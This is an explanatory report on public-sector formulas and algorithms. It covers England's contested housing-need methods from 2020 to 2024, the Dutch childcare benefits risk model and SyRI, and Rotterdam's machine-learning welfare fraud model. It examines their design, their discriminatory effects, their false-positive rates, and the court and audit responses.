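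The ten-year comparison also had flaws. It began in 2009, just after the financial crisis, and Savills, a property firm, calculated that starting a year later would remove more than 20,000 homes from the national total. Savills also found that the formula set Liverpool's need about 7% below its baseline. Homes there cost 4.22 times earnings, above the formula's threshold of 4, but the formula reduced the city's need because the ratio had fallen by 0.33 over the decade.

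Seely argued that local earnings were the wrong measure for the Isle of Wight, because many buyers there are retirees who pay with money from selling a home on the mainland. Their purchases raise prices but not local earnings, so the ratio of prices to earnings overstates how many homes local workers need. He did not dispute that young islanders needed homes, but he doubted that a higher housing-need figure would get them built.

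May said the formula could make councils grant more permissions but could not make developers build. Seely put the number of homes with permission but not yet built at 900,000. Lichfields expected London to fall at least 50,000 homes a year short of its number. In that case, England would build fewer than 290,000 homes a year even if every other council met its number. The government had set the total above 300,000 to allow for permissions that never become homes, but London's shortfall alone would have used up that allowance.

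### The choice to build where homes are least affordable

Steadier projections and a fairer base year would not have ended the revolt, because the formula was meant to assign large numbers of homes to districts with high prices. Pincher defended this aim, saying it couldn't be right that people should be unable to live where they most want or need to just because supply there had not kept up with demand. He also told MPs that he understood their concern about too many homes in the south and too few in the midlands and north.

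Lichfields thought the new method could be a bigger step forward than the old one, because it set an ambition closer to the goal of 300,000 homes a year. But it questioned whether England would reach that goal when the increases were so large in areas with Green Belt and other protected land. The Royal Town Planning Institute thought the method risked destroying large areas of southern countryside while leaving derelict urban land in the north unused. Part of the disagreement was about whether extra supply would help, as ministers assumed. Seely cited the institute's view that more building doesn't necessarily have a noticeable effect on prices, and May argued that developers would never build enough to bring prices down. If Seely and May were right, southern villages would lose fields with little benefit to first-time buyers.

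The rest of the dispute was about values. Someone who can't afford to live near work in Surrey gains little from a new home in Hull, but an existing Surrey resident may care more about the fields at the edge of town. The formula deliberately left out the loss of countryside, because councils were supposed to consider protected land at the next stage. But the government had proposed making future numbers binding. Ministers promised to factor in land constraints before setting those numbers, but had not said how (House of Commons Library, 2021). In Windsor and Maidenhead, where homes cost nearly 14 times earnings, about 84% of the land was constrained. MPs had good reason to fear that a first-stage number with no allowance for countryside would be hard to reduce later.

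### What replaced the formula

On December 16, Robert Jenrick, the housing secretary, announced that most of the country would keep the old method. London and 19 other large cities would get the number that method produced plus 35%. Jenrick (2020) argued that cities already had schools, shops and transport, and that many had disused land. The pandemic was also emptying offices and shops that could become homes.

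The change gave southern and rural districts what their MPs wanted, and Wokingham went back to about 800 homes a year. Based on Turley's August figures, Manchester's number would be about 3,500 instead of 1,645. Adding 35% to London's old number gives about 96,000, slightly more than under the withdrawn formula. Richard Watts, the Labour leader of Islington council in London, called the new number impossible. The Library reports that he accused ministers of moving homes from Conservative areas to Labour cities. Paul Brocklehurst, a developers' representative, called the decision "a highly regressive lurch backwards".

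The 2020 formula had flaws, but its replacement shows that the government dropped it because its own MPs rejected the tradeoff. Ministers changed which places had to accept more homes and kept the national total at around 300,000. They also kept the previous formula's outdated 2014-based household projections, which they would have changed if poor inputs had driven the withdrawal. The consultancy Turley complained in *If it's broken, you'd fix it, wouldn't you?* that a short-term fix from 2018 would now guide housebuilding for years.

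### Weaker numbers, then a new formula

Facing another revolt by Conservative MPs in 2022, Jenrick's successor, Michael Gove, announced that the number would become "an advisory starting point". In *2022 Statement on the Planning System*, Gove (2022) promised to put local communities at the center of planning. A committee of MPs warned that if the numbers were only advisory, having more councils with plans would not necessarily lead to more homes, according to the UK government's reply to the committee. The government still weakened the requirement in December 2023.

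Labour won the general election in July 2024 with a promise to build 1.5 million homes in five years. That December it adopted a new standard method, which the UK government's *Housing and economic needs assessment* (2024) sets out:

need = 0.8% of existing homes × [1 + 0.95 × (A − 5)/5]

Here A is the average affordability ratio over the latest five years with data, and places where A is 5 or less get no uplift. The new method uses the number of existing homes instead of household projections, so new projections can no longer halve a town's baseline, as happened in Slough. It also drops the comparison with ten years earlier, which had caused the odd result in Liverpool, and averages the ratio so that one unusual year matters less.

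The formula now in use keeps the tradeoff that Conservative MPs rejected. Each point on the ratio above 5 adds 19% to the baseline, about three times what a point on the current ratio added in 2020. ONS's *Housing affordability in England and Wales* for 2025 puts the ratio at 10.6 in London and 5.0 in the North East. At those ratios, the formula would roughly double London's baseline and leave the North East's unchanged.

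In three rural districts that The Ground Level (2026), an online explainer, describes, the new numbers are close to those of 2020 or higher:

| Homes a year | Old method, 2020 | Withdrawn formula, 2020 | New method, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotswold | 487 | 1,209 | 1,036 |
| East Hampshire | 623 | 932 | 1,142 |
| Forest of Dean | 370 | 608 | 600 |

The national total is also higher, at 370,000 homes a year compared with 337,000 in 2020, but London's figure is lower. The previous method, which added extra homes for cities, gave London 98,822 homes a year by 2024, according to the UK government's *Outcome of the proposed revised method*. The new one gives it about 88,000. This moves more of the homes back towards smaller towns and the countryside, which Conservative MPs had fought to prevent. In the same package of reforms, the government told councils to review the boundaries of the Green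 Belt, the protected land around many cities, if they couldn't find enough sites elsewhere.

The new government consulted before making these changes. It reported that supporters welcomed the clarity, while opponents wanted to keep more local discretion. Ministers went ahead despite the opposition. Better inputs may have helped them adopt a tradeoff that earlier politicians had refused, but the election probably mattered more. The new government had campaigned on building more homes, and its large majority made it much less dependent on MPs from the districts that stood to lose.

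### Councils and building since 2024

Officially, the number is still a measure of need that ignores constraints, and councils may argue that they can't meet it. But The Ground Level warns that a plan for fewer homes will almost certainly fail its examination by a government inspector. Cotswold's existing plan, from 2018, provides for 420 homes a year, and its new number is about two and a half times that. A December 2025 draft of the national planning framework proposed bringing back some form of cap, which suggests that ministers had taken some notice of complaints about very large increases.

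The government has not yet held councils to the new numbers in the Housing Delivery Test, its main test of delivery, which compares the homes built in each area over three years with the homes required. The UK government's *Housing Delivery Test 2025 measurement technical note* covers the years up to March 2025 and uses the previous version of the standard method.

It is also too early to judge the new method by national building figures. England added about 208,600 homes in the year to March 2025, far below the method's figure of 370,000, but the method was in force for less than four months of that year, and most of those homes had permission long before it took effect. In 2020 Pincher told MPs that a local plan took an average of seven years to complete and the permissions that followed took another five. At that pace, it could be well into the 2030s before anyone knows whether a higher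 number leads to more homes or, as May predicted, only to more unused permissions.

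## The Dutch childcare benefits risk model and SyRI

During the 2010s the Dutch government used two national systems to choose whom to check for mistakes or fraud. The tax authority ran a risk model that scored applications for childcare benefit. The social affairs ministry ran SyRI, which linked government records to look for suspicious patterns among the residents of poor neighborhoods. A court in The Hague ended SyRI in February 2020. In January 2021 the government resigned over its treatment of parents who had claimed childcare benefit.

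### Paying first and checking later

Parents in the Netherlands who work or study can claim back part of the cost of registered daycare, up to 96% for the poorest families and a third for the richest. The tax authority's benefits office pays in advance and works out the final amount after the year ends. Parents who received too much must return the difference. About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

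Paying before checking gets money to families quickly but leaves the scheme open to abuse. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Political pressure for a tougher approach had been growing since 2011, and the case added to it. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to look for organized abuse, and the benefits office began using its risk model.

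### How the model scored an application

The head of the benefits office told investigators that the model was meant to catch mistakes early, so that parents would not face a large bill at the end of the year. The office trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It gave each new application a risk score from 0 to 1, which was higher the more the application resembled the incorrect ones.

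The model compared applications on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and its daycare center. Training produced a scorecard that gave points to each value of each indicator, and every month the model added up the points for all new applications and changes. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically. One employee said the 100 highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers, while the office wrote that caseworkers in principle checked everything above 0.8, and then the next-highest scores.

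One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer was worth 8 points and the other −1, and the head of the office confirmed that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk. Nationality alone could not produce a high score, because an application had to score on several indicators, but it could push an application that was already close to the threshold over it.

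Nationality affects the right to childcare benefit only indirectly. Most foreign parents qualify if they have a residence permit, and EU citizens qualify by registering with a Dutch municipality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no indicator in the model for either condition. To find applicants with no right to the benefit, the office could have checked their residence status, which it already received from the population register.

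The Dutch government later argued that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International replied in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), its study of the model, that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, even though the model treated all foreign nationalities alike.

The training examples could also have passed on officials' earlier suspicions. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants both make mistakes in one application out of ten. If officials check 50 people in the first group and 200 in the second, they will find about 5 mistakes and 20 mistakes. A model that treats the unchecked applications as correct will learn that the second group is four times as risky. Nobody has shown how much this effect influenced the Dutch model's scores, but officials did search for suspects by nationality in other parts of their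 work.

The childcare benefits risk model may not have been fully self-learning, although Amnesty International called it a self-learning black box. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) found no fully self-learning algorithms among those that ministries reported, because people were always involved in the learning. The benefits office gave investigators eight scorecards dated between March 2016 and April 2019, which suggests that it updated the model at intervals. A scorecard is also fairly easy to read, but the model was opaque to caseworkers because the office did not show them which indicators had raised a score.

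### What followed a high score

A caseworker reviewed the application and could check the data, phone the parents, ask for documents or invite them to a counter. The office could withhold payment during this review. Amnesty International describes this as a suspension of benefits. The tax authority called it a delay and said that it paid any arrears once a caseworker had approved the application. For parents with monthly daycare bills, a long delay would have felt much like a suspension.

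Caseworkers could label a parent a fraudster for even a small error. Parents who asked which document was missing or which detail was wrong often got no answer, so they couldn't correct the mistake or prove they hadn't made one.

The worst consequences came from a rule on repayment. The office could reclaim all the benefit it had paid and stop future payments if the daycare contract lacked a signature or the parents paid their own share of the cost late or incompletely. Suppose a family on the highest rate has a daycare bill of €15,000, of which the state pays €14,400 and the family owes €600. If the family pays €100 too little, it could have to repay the whole €14,400. A family on the lowest rate that made the same mistake would have to repay about €5,000. Poorer families received higher rates, so they faced larger repayments on the same daycare bill.

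A second rule made the debt harder to manage. If parents labeled as fraudsters had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000, the office assumed, without checking, that they had acted with intent or gross negligence, and they could not repay in installments. Amnesty International reports that the office used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster. Under the full-repayment rule, one late payment could easily push a family over that threshold.

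The tax authority also had a financial reason to be strict, because it had to show that its new methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. This rewarded it for reclaiming benefits whether or not the accusations were right. Some families lost their homes or went bankrupt, and some parents divorced under the strain.

### Separating the model from the rule

Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. Even a perfectly accurate and fair model would have found missing signatures, and officials would still have reclaimed the full benefit from parents who had forgotten to sign. If officials had reclaimed only the money a family had no right to, the real model would still have discriminated against foreign parents by subjecting them to more delays and paperwork, but it would have ruined far fewer people.

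The rule came from a strict reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted that reading until October 2019. Parents who appealed before then were unlikely to win, even if they could show that their error was trivial.

Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. At least 97% of these applicants came under suspicion only because they shared a nationality with the people in the alert. Officials referred to one group of families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

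Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, published odds ratios comparing how often people of foreign descent and other recipients reached each stage. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio for selection by the model in 2018 was 5.74, so if the model selected 1% of the other recipients that year, it selected about 5.5% of those of foreign descent.

| Stage | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
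|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Investigation by the organized-abuse team | 16.10 | not applicable |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| The tax authority's blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The gap was widest in the cases handled by the organized-abuse team, where officials used nationality to widen their searches. The gap was also very large for the risk model, but it can't confidently be attributed entirely to the nationality indicator, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens and got the same points for nationality as any other citizen. Other indicators may have counted against them. The ratios also don't show how accurate the model was, since that depends on how many of the selected applications contained mistakes.

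### Who raised the alarm

The first warnings about nationality came from people who worked with the parents. A childminding agency in Eindhoven found in 2016 that the tax authority kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher. A daycare center in Almere complained after the authority stopped benefits for half of its parents, nearly all of whom were of foreign origin. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws jointly investigated the suspicions and brought them to a wide audience.

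The data protection authority received a tip in April 2017 and a similar one in July. That month the tax authority told the regulator by letter that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Almost two years later, the head of the benefits office admitted that the first statement was wrong and the second not entirely complete. In January 2020 the office's system still held second nationalities for 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit. The population register had stopped recording second nationalities for Dutch citizens six years earlier.

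Others had warned about the repayments. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticized the office for treating 232 families disproportionately harshly, and four public advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The government did not accept how large the problem was until 2020.

### The authority's findings and the government's resignation

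In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the benefits office had broken privacy law by keeping second nationalities it did not need, using nationality in the risk model, and using nationality to look for organized fraud. The office could not show that it needed the data for any of the three. The authority also found the last two practices discriminatory, because the difference in treatment was out of proportion to its aim.

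The state secretary for finance accepted these conclusions, according to the later *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Tweede Kamer, 2021). In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister, who is responsible for the tax authority, €2.75 million. The regulator's chair said that things had gone terribly wrong at the benefits office, the IT news site Computable reported. In April 2022 the regulator imposed a further fine of €3.7 million for the blacklist.

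The parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* found in December 2020 that for years parents had had no chance of proving their innocence. The cabinet resigned on January 15, 2021, and admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. A second parliamentary inquiry, into Dutch fraud policy more widely, found in February 2024 that all branches of the state had failed people.

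The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money, a total of at least €570 million. The government also promised payments to about 70,000 children. These totals include everyone the benefits system had harmed, whether or not the model had selected them. Amnesty International objected that a flat sum did not reflect what had happened to each family and included nothing for discrimination. The procedure was so complicated that some parents faced waiting years. By 2025 the expected cost had risen to several billion euros, and officials were still working through claims.

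The risk model ran for at least six years, from 2013 until some time after April 2019. The office removed the nationality indicator in October 2018, eighteen months after the first tip to the data protection authority. By then the office had used it for about five years, and no court had examined it.

### What SyRI linked

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) grew out of earlier attempts to catch benefit fraud by comparing files. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, officials in 65 municipalities used water bills to check whether people on social assistance lived where they said they did. After the data protection authority criticized this, officials linked the files in a closed environment they called the black box. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis in 2014.

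Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to apply SyRI to an area. The Hague District Court (2020) listed the 17 categories of data the regulations allowed, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance. In 2014 the Council of State, which advises on new laws, could hardly think of any personal data that fell outside the list.

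A foundation that handled data for the municipalities first replaced names and addresses with codes. It then compared the linked files with a risk model, a set of indicators each worth a number of points. If a person's total passed a cutoff, the foundation restored the name and sent the file to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate. The analysts removed cases with an innocent explanation and sent risk reports on the others to the bodies that had asked for them. A report could stay on a register for up to two years, and the person learned of it only by asking or when an investigation began. A report was not proof of an offence, and officials had to investigate before imposing a penalty.

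The state gave a few examples of what might count against someone. One was renting several garages and registering several vehicles within a short time while on benefits. Another was very low water use, which could mean that someone who gets the higher benefit for single people actually lives with a partner elsewhere. Vervloesem (2020), in *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, points out that a frugal person or a broken meter would produce the same bill. The state also told the court that rarer indicators earned more points. Such a score measures how unusual a person's records are, and only an investigation could show whether they meant fraud.

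### What SyRI produced

After the 2014 law, the ministry announced five SyRI projects in what officials considered problem areas, one each in Eindhoven, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel and two in Rotterdam. Rotterdam was also building its own welfare fraud model. Vervloesem reports that only two of the five projects went ahead and that the newspaper de Volkskrant found in 2019 that SyRI had not detected any new cases of fraud.

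The SyRI project in Capelle, a town next to Rotterdam, is the best documented because an opposition MP, Kathalijne Buitenweg, kept asking about it. *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Buitenweg and Van Ark, 2018) shows how hard it was to get a clear answer. Buitenweg had read that officials investigated 113 cases in Capelle and found no offence in 62 of them. Tamara van Ark, the state secretary for social affairs, replied that another part of the project had selected those cases. SyRI had produced 137 risk reports, which came down to 41 addresses. The ministry had destroyed the data, as the law required, and could no longer reconstruct the whole procedure. The foundation had kept its own files from Capelle and Eindhoven for almost a year and a half longer than the law allowed.

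A year later, Buitenweg and Van Ark (2019) returned to the 41 addresses. This time Van Ark said the addresses had not been used in any investigation because some data fields had been wrong when the files were linked. A draft report instead said that most of the information was out of date or already known to the agencies. In a third exchange, Buitenweg and Van Ark (2020) established that the ministry had published the draft by mistake and had used different versions of the report in its answers. Van Ark couldn't find out why the passage was missing from the final version, but confirmed that, as far as anyone could trace, SyRI had led to no investigation in Capelle.

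This is poor evidence that SyRI worked, but also weak evidence about the model itself. Nobody investigated the 41 addresses, so they can't be used to calculate a false positive rate. The model might have been good and the data bad, or the model might have been useless, and after five years of projects the ministry had no results that could settle the question.

### The case against SyRI

The data protection authority and the Council of State had objected to SyRI before it started, but campaigners finally stopped it. In March 2018 a coalition that included the Platform for Civil Rights Protection, Privacy First and the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists sued the state. The country's largest trade union joined them. The campaigners also ran a media campaign called "Suspected from the outset".

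Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, wrote to the court in support of the case against SyRI. He did not dispute that welfare fraud exists, but compared SyRI to inspectors knocking on every door in a poor area while leaving richer areas alone. Vervloesem gives estimates of about €150 million a year for welfare fraud and €22 billion for tax fraud, which make the choice to target welfare fraud look odd.

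The ministry kept the model secret because it feared that fraudsters would change their behavior if they knew the indicators. This argument is somewhat convincing for indicators that people can easily manipulate, but less so for those that were already public. Vervloesem also notes that it's hard to imagine someone leaving a tap running to hide fraud.

### The judgment of February 2020

The court decided the SyRI case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A government may interfere with private life for certain purposes, including the country's economic well-being, but the interference must be necessary and fairly balanced against its purpose. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the court had to decide whether the interference was justified.

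The court sided with the state on the value of fighting fraud. It accepted undisputed estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud, and agreed that the government should use new technology against it. When the campaigners argued that SyRI had not caught anyone, the court answered that European case law did not require the state to prove in advance that the system was effective. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* welcomed the ruling but found it somewhat disappointing that the court had treated fraud detection as a pressing social need.

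The state lost when the court weighed SyRI's benefits against its intrusion into private life. The state maintained that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, while the campaigners suspected data mining and self-learning software. The court wrote that it could not tell who was right, because the state had not disclosed the model, its indicators or any other information the judges could check. It was willing to assume that SyRI did not use self-learning methods at the time, but the law would have allowed the ministry to add them later.

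Because of this secrecy, the court could not check the inspectorate's claim that it had validated the indicators. People with a risk report could not defend themselves without knowing what had led to it. The court also saw a risk that SyRI would connect fraud with low income or a migration background, since the ministry had used it only in problem areas. The second round of checks, by human analysts, did not remove that risk because their method was also secret.

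The judges also objected to the amount of data. Each participating agency decided whether it needed to supply its own files, and no independent body reviewed all the data together before a project began. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud. The state had assessed the privacy risks when it drafted the law but did not do so again for each project.

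The court concluded that the law was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the interference, and declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. It did not rule out linking files to find fraud. Earlier courts had accepted this when it involved small sets of data and objective criteria, but the court distinguished those cases from SyRI. It also refused to order the state to publish the risk models from two of the projects, which the campaigners could seek through a separate procedure.

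The SyRI ruling was a response to a flawed system rather than a rejected tradeoff, although the court used the words "fair balance." Nobody had calculated the tradeoff, and the court had estimates of how much fraud there was but none of how much SyRI would recover or how many innocent people it would flag. It stopped SyRI because the law behind it was unlawful, largely because outsiders could not check the system. Better evidence of accuracy would not have been enough by itself, since the judges also objected to the large amount of data SyRI could use and the lack of independent review. But the ministry would have had a much stronger case if it had tested SyRI and published the results.

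### After SyRI

SyRI had a legal basis for just over six years. The government did not appeal the ruling. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), a letter to the lower house of parliament dated April 23, Van Ark explained that SyRI had not proved efficient, effective, or useful to the agencies meant to use it, a reason that had little to do with privacy. No projects were running, and no new requests had come in for some time.

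Van Ark still wanted to develop a new instrument with better safeguards. The next day the government introduced a bill to let partnerships of public bodies process shared data, and critics immediately called it "Super SyRI". NL Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, citing the risk of discrimination.

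## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, 2017–2021

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to call in for a benefits check. In April 2021, three months after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government, the city's own auditors published a critical report, which led the city to shelve the model later that year. The public did not yet know how the model worked, but journalists have since obtained it and its data, so outsiders now know far more about it than about SyRI.

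### What went into the model

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare, and the city checks up to 6,000 of them a year. Until 2021 it chose some of them at random, others by theme (such as single men in a particular neighborhood), and about 1,000 a year using the model. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018.

In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2022), the interior minister passed on Rotterdam's reasons for using the model. The city argued that it could not check every welfare recipient within a year or two, and that the model spared people whose benefits were probably correct an unnecessary interview.

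The city trained the model on the records of 12,707 people it had already investigated, to find patterns that separated those who had committed a violation, about half of them according to investigators, from the rest. According to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article supported by the Pulitzer Center, the model's 315 inputs included age, gender, neighborhood, the length of the person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports.

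Fifty-four of the model's inputs were caseworkers' opinions, such as whether a client could persuade other people. Where a form had space for comments, the program recorded only whether the caseworker had written anything. A comment that a client showed no desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect as a comment that the client did. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their notes.

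The inputs did not include ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 of them concerned language. One was a numerical code for the language a person spoke. About half the people in the data had the code 0, and the city could not explain what the code meant.

### From 500 small trees to one score

The model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. In Rotterdam's model, each tree had up to nine questions and assigned the person a number based on the answers.

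A single tree makes many errors, so the program builds the next one to correct them. In a simplified, invented example, half the people in the records had a violation, so everyone starts with a score of 0.5. The first tree raises the score to 0.6 for people under 30 and lowers it to 0.4 for everyone else. But young people who have lived at the same address for years rarely had a violation, so 0.6 is too high for them. The next tree uses time at the address to lower their scores. Rotterdam's program built 500 trees this way and combined their numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

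The childcare benefits model had a scorecard that showed how many points each answer was worth, but a boosted model has no such list. If one tree first separates people by gender, it may then use different characteristics to score men and women, so having children could raise one person's score and barely change another's. To find the effect of a characteristic, analysts have to change it and see how the scores change.

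City staff ranked all recipients by score. Anyone in the top 10% could be called, but the city usually called only the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores and skipped those it had checked recently. A caseworker then reviewed the person's documents and decided whether to change the benefit. Some cases led to home visits, where investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there.

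In 2021, the model selected Pepita Ceelie, who is chronically ill. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) reports that Ceelie had to explain a €150 gift from a brother for a sixtieth birthday. The city took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing.

### How reporters rebuilt it

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with WIRED, needed nearly two years to get the model. Its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) recounts that the newsroom sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city later handed over the finished model too, when it faced possible court action.

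Rotterdam refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. The reporters found that the web file with the charts also contained the real records, without names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data. The reporters kept it until publication because they judged that the public interest justified it.

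They ran two kinds of test, and counted a person as flagged if their score was in the top 10% for the training data. One test compared real groups, such as the men and women in the records. But the women may differ from the men in age, income or housing, so a gap between their scores does not show that gender caused it.

In the other test, the reporters made two copies of the records, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other. They scored each person in both copies and compared the results. They did the same for the other inputs, but had to follow more than 130 rules about which facts go together. For example, a person with no children cannot have a positive number of children. They also repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones, and mostly got similar results.

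When only gender changed, the model flagged women about 1.25 times as often as men. Women's average score was almost 0.02 higher, about twice the gap between the real men and women in the data, where other differences between the groups partly hid the effect of gender.

Parents were a little more than twice as likely as other people to get a high score. But when the reporters changed everyone's data to show one child, the share flagged was only 1.09 times the overall rate. Most of the gap therefore came from other traits common among parents, such as a past relationship.

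The model flagged people who had not met the Dutch language requirement almost twice as often as those who had. When the reporters set all the language-related inputs to poor Dutch for everyone, it flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they set them to good Dutch.

Age affected scores the most. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, and the youngest people scored highest.

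Small effects added up when the reporters changed the profile of a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam step by step until it matched "Sara", an invented single mother. They estimated the ranking from figures the city had given them, so the positions are approximate.

| Profile | Position on a list of 30,000 (above 27,000 is the top 10%) |
|---|---|
| Typical 30-year-old man | 16,815 |
| Woman instead of man | 21,357 |
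| Also has two children | 23,491 |
| Also single after a long relationship | 26,758 |
| Also struggling to pay bills | 28,717 |

In another test, the model flagged the records more than five times as often when it treated everyone as a migrant mother as when it treated everyone as a single Dutch man. The public can try such changes on *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a website that runs the reconstructed model.

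These tests show whom the model flagged, but not whether its flags were more often wrong for some groups, because the city did not release the outcomes of individual investigations. If parents did break the rules more often, even an accurate model would have flagged more of them. Still, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin, and the city came to regard the language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

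### Why most of the people it flagged had done nothing wrong

Rotterdam found some kind of violation in about 21% of random checks. The city's internal evaluation rated the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means the people the model picked were one and a half times as likely to have a violation, about 31.5% of them had one.

| Method of choosing 1,000 people | Violation found | Nothing wrong |
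|---|---|---|
| At random | 210 | 790 |
| By the model | 315 | 685 |

More than two-thirds of the people the model flagged would then have been false positives. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance chart for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is compatible with a 50% improvement, though it sounds harsher. Of 30,000 recipients, 6,300 (21%) have a violation and 23,700 do not. If the city called 1,000 people flagged by the model, it would reach 5% of the first group and 2.9% of the second. The chart Mitchell reviewed compares these two rates, which would be equal if the model picked people at random.

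By these figures, the model spared about 105 people a year an interview that would have found nothing, and it found 105 more violations than random selection would have. That is a small gain for a system that collected 315 facts about each of 30,000 people and directed suspicion mainly at young people, mothers and people with poor Dutch.

The figures look much worse if the aim is to find fraud, because most violations are not fraud. The training records put honest mistakes and deliberate cheating under the same label, and nobody has published how many cases were deliberate. If one in ten were, 630 of the 30,000 recipients would have cheated. If the model found them no better than it found other violations, about 32 of the 1,000 people it selected would be cheats.

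A far better model would also struggle with such a low rate of fraud. If a model flagged 80% of the cheats and only 10% of everyone else, it would catch 504 of the 630 cheats but also flag 2,937 of the other 29,370 people. More than 85% of the people it flagged would not have cheated, because honest people far outnumber cheats.

### Learning from past suspicion

The training data covered only people whom the city had investigated, so it did not represent welfare recipients in general. The city had selected some of them at random, but most through other routes, such as anonymous tips and themed investigations. About 50% of the records showed violations, compared with 21% in random checks.

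Officials can make a group look riskier by checking more of its members, as may have happened with the childcare benefits model. Selecting people differently can have the same effect, even if officials check equal numbers from each group. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have a violation. Officials check 1,000 men at random and find 200 violations. They check 1,000 women only after tips from neighbors and find 500, because tips turn up violations more often than random checks do. A program trained on these 2,000 records will rate women as two and a half times as risky as men, even though both groups have the same violation rate in the city.

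Annemarie de Rotte, Rotterdam's director of income, declined to give details of how the city had selected the people in the data, so nobody outside the city government knows which groups the selection affected. The sample clearly had too few young people, though. Only 52 of the 12,707 people were under 27, while about 880 would have matched the welfare population. The model still treated youth as the strongest sign of risk. Scores fell with age across all the ages the reporters tested, so the pattern did not rest on those 52 people alone, but they were almost all the evidence the model had about the youngest recipients.

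Rebuilding the model every year could have made this worse, because the city added the results of its latest investigations, including those of people the previous model had picked. If the model sent officials to check more young mothers, the next version's training data would include more violations by young mothers and few of those by people who hadn't been checked. Random checks limited this effect, but they made up only part of the data.

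The label also distorted the model in another way. The law requires recipients to report changes in their income or living situation, and Rotterdam acknowledged that many did not understand how to do this. Someone with poor Dutch is more likely to make a mistake on a form. Julia Dressel, who studies algorithms in criminal justice, argued that the model turned such mistakes into an apparent link between poor Dutch and fraud.

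Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it aimed to discover changes quickly, so that people would not receive too much or too little for long. A single label for all violations makes sense for that purpose, because it covers mistakes as well as fraud. A high score then meant that a person might need help with a form, yet the city called the project "welfare fraud analytics", as in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018).

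### Who stopped the model, and when

One of the WIRED articles correctly attributes the suspension to the Rotterdam Court of Audit, the city's own auditor, while the other attributes it to an ethical review that the Dutch government commissioned. The Netherlands Court of Audit also reported on algorithms in early 2021, but it examined those of the national government, which may explain the confusion.

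Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's audit office, published *gekleurde technologie* ("colored technology") on April 15, 2021. The auditors found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms, had nobody with overall responsibility for them, and did not evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. Welfare recipients could not find out how the model had contributed to their invitation to an interview, and the city had done too little to prevent biased results from inputs such as low literacy. The city's executive accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations.

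Four days later, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten, which had helped defeat SyRI in court, wrote to the city council. They asked it to stop profiling people by algorithm until it was clear whether the city could do so lawfully (FNV and Platform Burgerrechten, 2021).

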